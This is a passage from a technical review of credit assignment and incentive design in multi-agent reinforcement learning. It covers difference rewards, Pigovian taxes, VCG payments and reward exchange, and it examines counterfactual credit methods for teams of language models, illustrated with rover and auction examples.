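|---|---|---|
| G with rover 3 minus G without it, if teammates can react | −12 | 12 |
| Distance between the numbers of teammates at each site | 3 | 3 |
| Influence on the two teammates | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Size of the change in G if rover 3 acts at random | 6 | 6 |

Only the first row shows whether the team would be better off without rover 3.

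### A guide to exploration

An influence bonus is meant to get agents to try actions with large effects, not to judge the agents. They then learn from the task reward which effects are worth repeating. This could help the rovers discover the site worth 12 that needs two of them.

In *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Lee and Han (2025) measure how much each part of the state changed, such as the position of a box, and subtract how much it would have changed on average if one agent had acted at random. They do this for each agent and add up the results. In their simplest test, two agents have to push the same box to a wall, and a single agent can hardly move it.

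Suppose a box moves by 1 if both agents push it and doesn't move otherwise, and an agent acting at random pushes it a fifth of the time. When both push, each agent's influence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, for a total of 1.6. When only one pushes, the total is −0.2. The measure therefore rewards joint effort. But because it uses only the size of the movement, pushing the box away from the wall would score as well as pushing it towards the wall.

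The method then gives more weight to influence on parts of the state that seldom change in varied ways, such as box positions, and less to influence on parts that change all the time, such as agent positions. It also increases the bonus for parts that the agents have recently been influencing, which encourages them to keep pushing the same box.

Only the full method solved the task. Versions with just one kind of focus failed. An earlier method that rewarded influence on the same parts of the state also failed, so knowing which parts to focus on wasn't enough. Park and colleagues also tested their method on StarCraft battles and simulated football, with a reward only for the final outcome. Their method had the highest success rates overall. In one battle, the agents learned to attack enemies one at a time, because an enemy's health changed much more when they all fired at it together.

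In football, the method often gave a high weight to the opposing goalkeeper's position, and the agents learned to disrupt the keeper and scored more often. Disruption was useful here because the keeper was an opponent, which the agents could learn only from the reward for winning.

The bonus can still distort what agents learn, because it isn't potential-based, the form of reward shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged. Agents may come to prefer influence to success at the task, and Park and colleagues found that this made training unstable when they gave the bonus too much weight.

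## Self-interested agents: externalities, payments and taxes

Many agents already have rewards of their own, such as the apples they pick in Cleanup or the profit they earn for the company that runs them. The group's result is then usually the total of everyone's rewards, which economists call welfare. An agent that learns only from its own reward ignores what it does to the others. That effect is its externality:

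externality of i = others' total reward with i − others' total reward without i

An absent agent earns nothing, so adding the agent's own reward rᵢ gives its contribution to welfare:

rᵢ + externality of i = everyone's total with i − everyone's total without i

If G is the total of everyone's rewards, this is the difference reward. Suppose each rover belongs to a different company, and the rovers at a site split its worth equally. Rover 1 is at A and rover 3 is at B:

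| Rover 2's site | Own share | Others' total with rover 2 | Others' total without it | Externality | Own share plus externality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 11 | 16 | −5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 4 |

Rover 2 prefers A if it considers only its own share, because the 5 it takes there comes entirely from rover 1's share. If it has to pay for that 5, it prefers C. Economists call such a charge a Pigovian tax, after Arthur Pigou, and a carbon tax is the best-known example. An agent with a positive externality would receive a payment instead.

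### What the winner of an auction pays

Economists also reached this quantity from another direction, by asking how to get people to reveal what something is worth to them. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, every agent reports how much it values each possible outcome, and a planner picks the outcome with the highest total. In the usual version, each agent then pays

payment = others' total value if i were absent − others' total value with i present

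An agent's payment is its externality with the sign reversed. Suppose two bidders want the same item, which is worth 10 to the first and 7 to the second. The first bidder gets the item and pays 7, the value the second would have had without it. The first bidder's net gain is 3, which equals its contribution, since the total value is 10 with it and 7 without it. The second bidder pays nothing because the first would get the item whether or not the second took part.

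An agent does best here by reporting its value honestly, for the same reason that raising D raises G. After paying, an agent has its own value plus the others' reported values, minus a term that its report can't affect. The planner picks the outcome with the highest reported total, so if the agent reports honestly, the planner picks the outcome that is best for that agent. If the first bidder bid 8, it would still pay 7, and if it bid 6, it would lose the item and its gain of 3. If the second bidder bid 11, it would win and pay 10 for something worth 7 to it.

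The VCG payment depends on the other agents re-planning without the winner. If the losing bidder still got nothing when the winner was absent, as in a difference reward with fixed teammates, the item would go unused. The winner's contribution would then be 10, and it would pay nothing.

The planner also has to rely on the agents' reports, while a designer who computes D knows G. No bidder gains by lying alone, but two can gain by colluding. If the second bidder agrees to bid 1, the winner pays 1 instead of 7, and the two can split the 6 saved.

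Even the guarantee that a single bidder can't gain by lying can fail if the planner doesn't find the best outcome. For example, a faulty planner might give the item to the lower bidder unless the bids differ by more than 5. A bidder who values the item at 10 and bids 10 would then lose to a bid of 7, but could bid 13, win, pay 7 and come out 3 ahead. This is a serious problem for any planner that has learned only roughly which outcome is best.

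VCG payments also need not balance. Suppose a seller values the item at 7 and a buyer values it at 10. The buyer pays 7, which is what the seller gives up, and the seller receives 10, which is what the buyer gains. Each is better off by 3, but the trade creates a total gain of only 3, so somebody else has to pay the other 3. The gain is counted twice, once for each agent, as happens whenever two agents need each other to produce it.

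### Payments that keep up with new information

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) extends the payments to settings where agents may learn their valuations gradually and current decisions can affect later options. In each period, an agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others, both in that period and in the best future they could expect without it.

For example, two agents share a computer that can run one job a day. The first agent's job is worth 10, the second's is worth 7, and a day's delay reduces a job's worth by 10%. The best plan is to run the larger job first, for a total of 10 + 6.3 = 16.3. Without the first agent, the second's job would have run today and been worth 7, so the first agent pays 0.7 for the delay. It keeps 9.3, which is its contribution of 16.3 − 7. In the auction it would have paid 7, because the other bidder never got the item.

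Bergemann and Välimäki show that, whatever has happened so far, an agent can't gain by misreporting what it has learned if the others are honest, and never does better by dropping out. The result assumes that each agent's private information concerns only its own values and is independent of the others' information.

Calculating these payments requires finding the best long-term plan for the whole group and for each group with one agent missing. For the 168 agents in the bar, that would be 169 plans. A planner could learn to predict what each plan would achieve, but errors in its predictions could make it worthwhile for agents to lie.

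Several learned methods avoid calculating what would have happened without an agent by training a planner to choose incentives that lead to good results. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, take into account that the agents are learning too, so an incentive today changes how they behave later. In a simulated economy, their method found taxes that balanced productivity and equality better than those found by rival methods. Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2023), in *IQ-Flow*, report that incentives learned in advance did significantly better than a shared reward in two-player Cleanup.

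### LOPT's comparison with the best action

Hua, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *LOPT*, also train a planner, but they present its taxes as estimates of each agent's externality. They define the externality as

Eᵢ = Q(everyone's best actions) − Q(i's actual action, the others' best actions)

where Q is the expected total of everyone's present and future rewards. The comparison is therefore with the best thing the agent could have done, and not with its absence. Since nothing beats the best joint action, E is never negative. Suppose a cleaner could clear ten tiles of waste but clears nine. Its E is above 0 if the tenth tile would have raised the total, even though the others are far better off than they would be without it.

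The printed formula then adds E to the agent's reward, so an agent would gain more the further it lowered the total. The plus sign must be a mistake. Hua and colleagues report that their adjustment makes cooperation the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect. A bonus that is 0 for cooperating and positive for defecting could not have that effect. Their proofs also subtract E as a tax. They didn't release their code with the paper, so readers can't check which sign they used in it.

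Subtracting E doesn't fully repair the formula. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Defecting against a cooperator lowers the total from 6 to 5, so E is 1. The defector still has 5 − 1 = 4 after the tax, which is more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The harm to the other player is 3, and a tax of 3 would leave the defector with only 2. E is too small because it equals that harm minus the defector's own gain of 2, which the defector's reward already includes. If a lone defector got 4 instead of 5, E would be 2 and the tax would work, so the formula resolves only some versions of the dilemma.

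These errors don't necessarily affect the experiments, because the planner never calculates E. That would require knowing the best joint action, which is what the agents are trying to learn, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that they have to approximate it. Their planner sees the whole state and every agent's action. At each step it sets a tax rate for each agent, between 0 and 1, and decides how to divide the proceeds:

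adjustment for i = −(i's tax rate) × rᵢ + (i's share) × (total tax)

The planner can keep taxes in a "bank" and pay them out later. Its reward is the sum of the agents' rewards, minus a penalty if taxes and allowances don't balance over an episode.

Hua and colleagues argue that a planner that maximizes this total must end up with taxes equivalent to the ideal ones. But their proof shows at most that the taxes must be large enough to change behavior. In the example above, any tax above 2 would stop a player from defecting against a cooperator, so the planner has no reason to prefer a tax of 3, the actual harm, to one of 2.1 or 4. The learned taxes may be good incentives, but they aren't reliable measures of contribution. The planner also can't tax an agent that does harm without earning anything, such as a rover that spends the episode blocking a pass.

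### Levers, doors and dirty rivers

In the smaller version of Escape Room, one of the two test games, one agent has to pull a lever so that another can leave through a door. The one that leaves earns 10, and the one at the lever loses 1. An agent that changes position without escaping also loses 1, so selfish agents stay put or wait at the door for help that never comes. The best possible total is 10 − 1 = 9. In a version with three agents, two must pull the lever and the best total is 8. (Hua and colleagues list these two totals the wrong way round.)

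LOPT quickly reached the best total in both versions, and its agents escaped in a single step. Agents that learned only from their own rewards failed completely. LIO, an earlier method in which agents learn to reward one another, came close to the best total but was less stable.

The planner taxed the agent that escaped and paid the one at the lever, which Hua and colleagues describe as a tax on a negative externality. With two agents, that externality is only −1, because without the escaping agent, the other would have stayed put and got 0 instead of −1. The externality of the agent at the lever is 10. VCG payments would therefore charge the escaping agent 1 and pay its partner 10, leaving each with 9, and someone outside the game would have to supply the 9 not covered by the charge. A tax can produce the same behavior without outside money, because transferring any amount between 1 and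 10 from the escaping agent to its partner leaves both better off than if they had stayed put.

Hua and colleagues also tested LOPT in Cleanup, with plenty of waste and no apples at the start. With two agents, it came close to the best possible total on both a 7 × 7 and a 10 × 10 map. Several other methods, including ordinary PPO, also came close on the smaller map, which suggests that this version is barely a dilemma. In a more informative test, with five agents on an 18 × 25 map, LOPT did better than PPO, the social influence bonus and a method that also rewards curiosity.

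In one of the five-agent runs, one agent became a full-time cleaner, two cleaned part of the time and two only picked apples. The two pickers paid heavy taxes, which helped fund large allowances for the cleaner. This is a sensible division of labour, but the Cleanup experiments didn't compare LOPT with a plain shared reward. A designer who can already see and redistribute everyone's rewards could easily use a shared reward, so these experiments don't show whether LOPT's added complexity is justified.

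### Trading shares of reward

Reward exchange is much simpler. Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of whatever it earns and divides the rest equally among the others:

new reward for i = s × rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (others' total reward)

If s is 1, the agents are fully selfish, and if s is 1/n, they all receive the same reward. No one has to estimate what would have happened without an agent, and the payments always balance.

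When the rovers split each site's worth equally, rover 2's move from A to C lowers its own share by 1 and raises the others' total by 5. If each of the three rovers keeps a fraction s of its earnings and splits the rest equally between the other two, rover 2 gains from the move when s < 5 × (1 − s)/2, which means s must be below 5/7, or about 71%.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du et al., 2025) defines a game's self-interest level as the largest fraction of their own rewards that agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. A low level means that the agents have strong reasons not to cooperate. To estimate the level in more complex games, Willis and colleagues first trained agents without reward exchange, so that the agents could learn selfish behaviour. They then lowered s, the fraction kept, in steps and looked for the largest value at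 which the total reward was not significantly worse than the best they had found. They repeated this five times per game.

In Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest with seven agents, the average total was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its reward and 540 when it kept 29%, so the self-interest level lies between 29% and 33%. In Clean Up, also with seven agents, it lies between 25% and 29%.

Even the cooperative agents in Commons Harvest collected less in total than a single agent trained alone. Willis and colleagues point out that with fully shared rewards, all seven agents would be better off if one harvested as the lone agent did and the other six stayed idle in an empty corner. A group can therefore resolve its conflict of interest and still include agents it would do better without.

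*SocialJax* tested the same kind of exchange in nine games. It measures exchange by how much an agent gains when a teammate earns 1, relative to its gain when it earns 1 itself. That weight is 0 for selfish agents and 1 for a shared reward. The average total rewards in five of the games were:

| Game | Weight 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
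| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 |
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

A weight of 0.25 was enough in Coop Mining, where agents can mine iron alone or gold together. Gift Refinement needed a fully shared reward. Its tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away, but a selfish agent has no reason to give any back.

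In Clean Up, a weight of 0.5 did far better than a shared reward, even though a shared reward removes every conflict of interest. *SocialJax* attributes this to credit assignment, since an agent that keeps more of its own reward can more easily see what its actions achieved. Willis and colleagues explain a similar result the same way. Partial exchange makes learning easier but leaves some conflict of interest. A difference reward, where a designer can compute it, reduces the noise without creating any conflict.

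The two sets of experiments agree well on Clean Up. In a group of seven, a weight of 0.5 means that each agent keeps 1/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 25% of its reward, the level at which Willis and colleagues got their best result. The experiments agree less well on Harvest. A level of 29% corresponds to a weight of about 0.4, but on *SocialJax*'s open map even a weight of 0.75 wasn't quite enough to come within 5% of the best total. The maps and training methods differ, so a self-interest level probably describes both a game and the way its agents learn.

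Results from the mushroom game support this. Red mushrooms give a reward of 1 to the agent that eats them, while green ones give 2, split among all agents. In Willis and colleagues' five-agent version, exchange didn't help. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow, so even a selfish agent does best to eat green ones, which its teammates will later eat too. PPO agents learned this only if they started alone and teammates joined gradually. Otherwise they ate mostly red mushrooms and earned less reward even for themselves. But in *SocialJax*'s mushroom game, exchange raised the total reward from 232 to 415. Its agents may have missed the same delayed benefit, in which case exchange made up for poor foresight as well as selfishness.

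### Who would agree, and who would pay

A designer who trains all the agents can simply give them whatever rewards work best. Agents that belong to different owners have to accept the scheme, or somebody has to impose it. For the three rover companies, the results would be:

| | No scheme | Tax equal to the harm done | Each keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover 1 | 5 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Rover 2 | 5 | 4 | 5.2 |
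| Rover 3 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 |
| Total | 16 | 20 | 20 |

Rover 2 moves to C under both schemes. Its owner would reject the tax, which leaves rover 2 with 4 instead of 5. The tax also raises no money once rover 2 has moved, so it can't fund compensation. All three owners gain from the exchange, so they might well agree to it.

But the agreement would have to be binding, because once rover 2 is at C, rover 1's owner could withdraw and keep all 10 instead of 8.5. Rover 2 would then do better by going back to A, and the gain would disappear.

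Willis and colleagues suggest that fishing nations could exchange a proportion of their profits, which would give each less reason to overfish and more reason to keep the ocean healthy. They consider a single commitment in advance simpler than negotiating a payment for every action. But a nation that stayed out would benefit from the others' restraint while keeping all its own profits, so the countries with the most to gain from overfishing might be the last to sign. Equal terms may also deter a country that earns far more than the rest. Willis and colleagues propose letting different kinds of agents exchange different proportions, though they haven't tested this.

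Consent matters less if the agents can't do business elsewhere. Norman (2023), in *Pigouvian algorithmic platform design*, considers competing sellers whose pricing algorithms may learn to keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Regulators would struggle to judge such algorithms by inspecting them. Norman derives taxes that guarantee the best outcome for society in a model of this market, even if nobody knows in advance what that outcome is. A government could impose these taxes without the sellers' consent, which makes this the strongest case for using taxes on agents that no single designer controls. But the guarantee covers only one kind of pricing game, and sellers in a real market might be able to move to another platform.

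Reward exchange and LOPT move reward from some agents to others, so they need little or no outside money, but they depend on knowing each agent's true earnings. A company that hid half its profits would hand over only half as much. VCG payments remove a single agent's reason to lie about its values, but they may need a sponsor to cover a shortfall, as with the buyer and the seller. Changing the payments can do little to fix this. If agents may value the outcomes in any way, the only payments that always make honesty the best choice and still lead to the highest total are VCG payments, possibly with an added amount that the agent's own report can't affect.

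## Removing an agent from a team of language models

In a team of language models, an action is usually a whole message, such as a plan, a search result or a draft answer. COMA averages over every action an agent might have taken, but there are too many possible messages to list. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of 100 tokens, so a designer can only sample a few.

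When a designer removes an agent's message to measure its contribution, the later agents that read it have to act again without it. Suppose one model writes a plan and another follows it to answer a question. If the designer deletes the plan from the record but keeps the answer, the score doesn't change, so the plan appears to have contributed nothing, however good it was.

Many teams of language models work entirely in text, so a designer can often rerun them from an earlier moment, which isn't possible with a robot. If the record includes everything the later agents read, the designer can delete or replace one message at any point in a run and let the rest of the team carry on from there. The designer then observes the counterfactual outcome instead of predicting it. However, each new run takes computing time, and its result depends partly on chance because language models choose their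 words with some randomness.

### A Thinker and a Solver

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* applies the difference reward to a team of two. A Thinker reads a mathematics problem and writes out some reasoning. A Solver reads both and gives the final answer. For each problem, the method, CCPO, works as follows:

1. The Thinker writes four pieces of reasoning, and the Solver gives one answer based on each.
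2. The Solver answers the problem four more times without any reasoning to read.
3. Each piece of reasoning gets a credit equal to the score of the team's answer minus the score of one of the solo answers.

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the credit is 1 when only the team was right, −1 when only the Solver working alone was right, and 0 otherwise.

The solo scores can serve as a baseline for the Thinker without biasing its policy gradient because they don't depend on what it wrote in that run. They would depend on it if the Solver first read the Thinker's reasoning and was then told to ignore it.

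CCPO can't calculate the Solver's credit the same way, because without the Solver there is no answer to score. Giving a missing answer a score of 0 wouldn't help, since the Solver's contribution would then be the team's whole score, which is the shared reward. CCPO instead gives the Solver a blend of the team's score and the Solver's solo score. The weight on the team's score rises with the Thinker's past credits. It is 50% if the Thinker has made no difference on average, and 58% if its credits have averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6.

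The percentages of problems solved, with a shared reward first and CCPO second, were:

| Model | MATH500 | AMC23 | Gaokao 2023 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 61.0 | 20.0 → 35.0 | 43.9 → 41.6 | 13.6 → 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 51.8 → 53.4 | 25.0 → 35.0 | 38.7 → 39.5 | 16.5 → 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4 → 77.6 | 57.5 → 45.0 | 57.7 → 59.7 | 24.6 → 26.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 → 79.4 | 42.5 → 52.5 | 58.7 → 57.4 | 26.8 → 27.9 |

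CCPO did better in 13 of these 16 comparisons, but each figure comes from a single training run, and some of the tests are short. The drop from 57.5 to 45.0 on AMC23 is five problems out of 40. Even on MATH500, a score of about 76% has a standard error of 1.9 points, nearly as large as Qwen2.5-7B's gain. With a different training algorithm, CCPO lowered another model's MATH500 score from 87.0 to 84.4. CCPO also used more computation than the shared reward, since it generates twelve messages per problem instead of eight.

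The theory gives little reason to expect a gain either. The proof that CCPO can reduce noise compares it with the bare shared reward, but GRPO, the training algorithm behind the table, already subtracts the average score of the four attempts at each problem. If the team gets all four right and the Solver alone gets two right, the shared reward is the same for every attempt, so nothing changes. CCPO gives two pieces of reasoning a credit of 0 and the other two a credit of 1, so training discourages the first two and encourages the others, based only on which solo answer CCPO happened to pair with each. These errors cancel over many problems, but the shared reward doesn't have them. Subtracting the average of the four solo scores instead would avoid them, but that average is the same for all four attempts, so it would have no effect when GRPO compares them.

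The improvement may therefore come more from the Solver than from the Thinker. When the researchers removed the Thinker from the trained teams, the MATH500 score fell from 61.0 to 56.4 for the smallest model, from 53.4 to 52.0 for Llama and from 77.6 to 76.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Even alone, the Llama and Qwen2.5-7B Solvers did slightly better than the full teams trained on the shared reward.

### Comparing a message with other messages

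*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces C3, which compares a message with others that the same agent might have written. C3 returns to the point just before the message and has the agent write several alternatives. The rest of the team then finishes the run from each alternative, usually more than once. A message's credit is its average score minus the average score of the other alternatives. This estimates the same quantity as COMA's advantage, but it samples messages instead of using a full list and replaces the critic with real runs.

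The comparison leaves out the message's own score because a good message would otherwise raise the average it has to beat. With n alternatives and c runs of each, the variance of the credit due to luck is

σ² × n / (c × (n − 1))

where σ² is the variance of the score among runs that start from the same message. If a message leads to a right answer half the time, σ² is 0.25. With four alternatives and four runs of each, the credit then has a standard error of 0.29. That is enough to tell a very good plan from a very bad one, but not to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

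Deleting the message answers a different question. Suppose rover 1 is already at A and radios the other two before they choose. It is equally likely to send "I'm at A", which leads the others to B and C, or "A is the best site", which leads one to A and the other to B. If it sends nothing, both go to C and G is 14:

| Message | G | Credit by deletion | Credit against the average message |
|---|---|---|---|
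| "I'm at A" | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| "A is the best site" | 16 | 2 | −2 |

The second message is worse than the first, but it gets positive credit under deletion because it is still better than no message. The two kinds of credit differ by 4 in both rows.

Chen and colleagues prove that deletion changes what later agents see whenever they read the message word for word. While the agent is present, every prompt they receive contains its message. After deletion, every prompt has a gap there. Unless the agent sometimes writes nothing, the two sets of prompts don't overlap at all, so deletion tests the later agents on inputs they never get in a normal run. Any effect on the score then enters the credit:

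credit by deletion = (value of this message − average value of the agent's messages) + (average value of the agent's messages − value with no message)

C3 estimates only the first bracket. The second is the value of the agent's presence, which is the same for every message the agent might have written at that point. More runs give a more precise measurement of this value but don't make it smaller. The value is zero if no later agent reads the message, or if the later agents do just as well without it.

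Chen and colleagues call this offset a bias, whereas CCPO's proof shows that subtracting the score without the agent adds no bias. Both are right, because the offset distorts the estimate of a message's worth but leaves the ranking of the alternatives unchanged and drops out of the average update. The offset does matter when comparing credits across agents, because a poor message from an indispensable agent can get more credit than an excellent one from an agent the team barely needs. The second bracket is the relevant quantity for deciding whether to keep the agent.

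To measure the offset, Chen and colleagues deleted the first agent's message in a three-agent chain on 150 mathematics problems. They separately analyzed 52 problems where the message strongly influenced the final answer and the alternatives differed in value. On these, the offset averaged +0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its absolute value averaged 0.20, so removing the agent helped on some problems and hurt on others. Part of the 0.20 is due to chance, because the average for the agent's messages came from only 16 runs per problem.

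### Testing the estimates against more runs

C3 can rerun any message, so it can directly test other credit estimates. Chen and colleagues used two copies of the same small model, one writing a plan and the other following it. For each of 100 held-out problems, they ranked four alternative plans by their average scores over 16 fresh runs per plan. They then compared other rankings with this one using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

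C3's ranking, based on four separate runs per plan, had a correlation of 0.69. A critic trained on the same kind of runs from 400 other problems reached only 0.29. A second, independent set of 16 runs per plan had a correlation of about 0.73 with the first, so C3 did nearly as well with four runs as that set did with 16.

COMA's critic had a harder task because it had to predict each plan's value without running it, while C3 used 16 runs on every problem. The critic was also a small model trained on few examples. But COMA still did worse than C3 when its critic was trained on two or four times as many runs. This supports the suspicion that the critic is COMA's weakness.

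Chen and colleagues then trained the two-agent team with three methods, giving each the same number of complete runs per problem. MAPPO used a critic, while MAGRPO gave every message in a run the same score. With a limit of 512 tokens per message and five training runs per method, the MATH500 scores were 69.3% for MAPPO, 74.5% for MAGRPO and 82.8% for C3. C3 led MAGRPO by 8.28 points (95% confidence interval 7.48 to 9.08). On the other three tests, the differences between C3 and MAGRPO could be due to chance.

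Much of the lead also disappeared when messages could be longer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model scored 88.5% before any training, and C3 raised this to 89.5%. MAPPO reached 88.9%, and MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down and its score fell to 1.9%. The large gain under the tighter limit may therefore come more from learning to finish within the limit than from better mathematics. These results come from one trained model per method, so they can't show how often MAGRPO breaks down.

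C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO at the longer limit, even though it ran every alternative to the end. For each problem, it generated two plans and four answers to each plan, which makes ten messages. Eight separate runs, each with its own plan and answer, would take sixteen. C3 used the average score of the four answers to judge the plan, and compared the answers with each other to determine which to reinforce.

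### A planner and its workers

Larger teams often have a planner that splits a question into subtasks and hands them to workers, which search the web or run code. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a training method for such teams. A worker's credit is the score of the final answer, 1 or 0, minus the score the planner's answer gets when SHARP hides that worker's result. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, counting negative credits as 0. If three workers have credits of 1, 0 and −1, the average is 1/3.

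In one example, the team was asked what share of the world's Jews belonged to the largest group in 1931. A worker found the figure, 92%. Without that figure, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker's credit was 1.

In another example, a worker was asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. It reported that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties didn't exist yet. The team's answer followed this report and was marked wrong. Without the worker, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which was marked right. SHARP therefore classed the worker as harmful. The worker's credit did not reflect that its report was historically more accurate than the accepted answer.

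The method's name refers to the Shapley value, but each credit comes from a single removal instead of an average over smaller teams. If two workers find the same fact, both get a credit of 0, and so does the planner that sent them. Hiding one result while keeping the rest of the record can also understate a worker's contribution. Suppose the first worker identifies an author and the planner then asks a second worker where that author was born. The second question still names the author when the first result is hidden.

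The planner's credit may also discourage it from writing down an answer before it asks a worker. Suppose the planner writes down the right answer from memory and then asks a worker to check it. With the worker's result hidden, the planner can still answer correctly, so the worker's credit is 0 and the planner gets no bonus. If the planner doesn't write down its guess and then fails when the worker's result is hidden, it gets the full bonus, even though the final answer is the same. This can happen because the counterfactual term includes the planner's own earlier text, which CCPO's condition would rule out.

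SHARP adds these credits to the shared reward, along with a small reward for using tools correctly. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it averaged 32.56 on four question-answering tests, 1.75 points above the best competing method, which used a shared reward. The paper's headline gain of 14.05% over other multi-agent systems is a relative increase over the average of four competing methods, one of them untrained. On the test whose questions most resembled the training data, SHARP scored 47.0 without the removal credits, 47.6 with credits only for the planner, 48.0 with credits only for the workers and 50.8 with both.

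The share of harmful workers fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, and the share of useful ones rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. More than 80% still had a credit of 0. Some of these workers were surely unnecessary, but others may have duplicated a teammate's finding or done good work on a question that the team got wrong anyway. The extra runs nearly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. The trained team used about 8,300 tokens per question, down from 9,100.

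### When removal does worse than a shared reward

*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera, 2026) reports the opposite result. In its system, three agents describe the left, right and central parts of a chest X-ray, and a fourth combines their descriptions into a report. One version trained all four agents on a shared reward, the quality of the final report. The other gave each regional agent the report's score minus the score of a new report written without its description. The fourth agent kept the shared reward, for the same reason that CCPO can't remove the Solver.

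Removal did worse on every clinical measure in both sets of X-rays:

| X-rays | Reward | Facts and relations (RadGraph F1) | Findings (CheXbert F1) | Overall clinical accuracy (GREEN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Shared | 0.316 | 0.556 | 0.398 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Removal | 0.292 | 0.518 | 0.369 |
| IU X-ray | Shared | 0.365 | 0.516 | 0.659 |
| IU X-ray | Removal | 0.349 | 0.478 | 0.614 |

Baba and colleagues point out that the fourth agent never has to work with a missing description in normal use. The difference between the two scores therefore depends partly on how well that agent handles the omission. They conclude that a shared reward is enough for a short, structured task like this one.

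The gap can't mislead a regional agent on average if the report written without its description doesn't depend on what it wrote. But it can add noise. The variance of a difference between two scores is

variance of the actual score + variance of the alternative score − 2 × their covariance

If both scores are equally noisy, subtracting one from the other reduces the noise only when their correlation is above 0.5. In CCPO, the correlation is zero among attempts at the same problem, because the solo answers don't depend on the Thinker's reasoning. In the radiology system, both reports use the other two regional descriptions, so their scores should be somewhat correlated, but perhaps not above 0.5.

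This may also help explain why SHARP performed better. It weights the shared reward and the removal credit equally, which amounts to subtracting only half of the counterfactual term. That lowers the correlation needed from 0.5 to 0.25. The tasks and models differ too much to tell whether this was the reason.

### Using the same luck twice

For the rovers, both terms in the subtraction come from the same record, so another rover's mistake affects both and often cancels out. Two separate runs of a language model don't share random variation in this way, but using the same random numbers in both can make them share some of it.

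Suppose the Solver is right 60% of the time after one message and 50% of the time after another. With separate random numbers, the difference in score between one run of each has a variance of 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49. The two runs can instead share one random number between 0 and 1, with each run right if the number is below its chance of success. Their scores then differ only when the number falls between 0.5 and 0.6. The average difference is still 0.1, but the variance drops to 0.09.

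The improvement will be smaller with real text, because once two answers begin to differ, the same random number may pick unrelated words in each. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, notes that sharing random numbers can change the noise but not the quantity being estimated, as long as each run on its own still follows the team's normal behaviour. C3's noise formula assumes separate random numbers, so sharing them could lower its noise further where the two runs stay similar.

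### What the text leaves out

Replaying a run requires restoring everything that affects what happens next. Zhang distinguishes feeding the recorded text back into the model, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring the outside world. Feeding the text back in can give slightly different results from resuming the internal state, because small differences in how the hardware groups its calculations can change the next word. Zhang recommends repeating identical runs to measure how much they vary before interpreting a difference between two alternatives.

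Failing to restore the outside world is more serious. Suppose an agent can fetch a file from a main server or a backup. It chooses using a status signal that the log omits, uses each server half the time and always succeeds. If the backup always works and the main server is down half the time, choosing the backup raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points on average. If the main server always works and the backup is down half the time, choosing the backup lowers it by 50 points. Both situations produce the same log. Zhang uses a proof of this form to show that text records alone may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt.

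Chen and colleagues require the log to include tool results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. A designer who knows how a random part of the environment behaves can resample it, though this adds noise. If anything else affects the outcome, C3 has no guarantee. Their experiments avoid this problem because every agent works only from recorded text. An agent that edits a database or sends an email would be a much harder test.

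### Longer chains and larger teams

C3's noise formula doesn't include the number of agents, and in chains of up to ten the measured noise stayed within 10% of the prediction. But the differences between messages became much smaller as the chains grew. Chen and colleagues split the runs of each opening message in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives the same way. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten.

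In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the problem, which the others can already read. According to the paper's formula, ranking this agent's messages as reliably as in the two-agent team would take about 230 runs of each alternative instead of four. A designer may reasonably skip the extra runs, since a message that hardly affects the result needs little credit or blame.

Longer chains also need more computation, because an early message has more agents after it. With four alternatives at every point and four runs of each, crediting every message requires generating 24 new messages in a chain of two and 760 in a chain of ten, unless the designer reuses runs as C3 does in training. Spreading a fixed number of runs over the whole chain stops working as the chain grows. Eight runs divided among five agents leave an average of fewer than two alternatives each, so some messages have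 nothing to be compared with.

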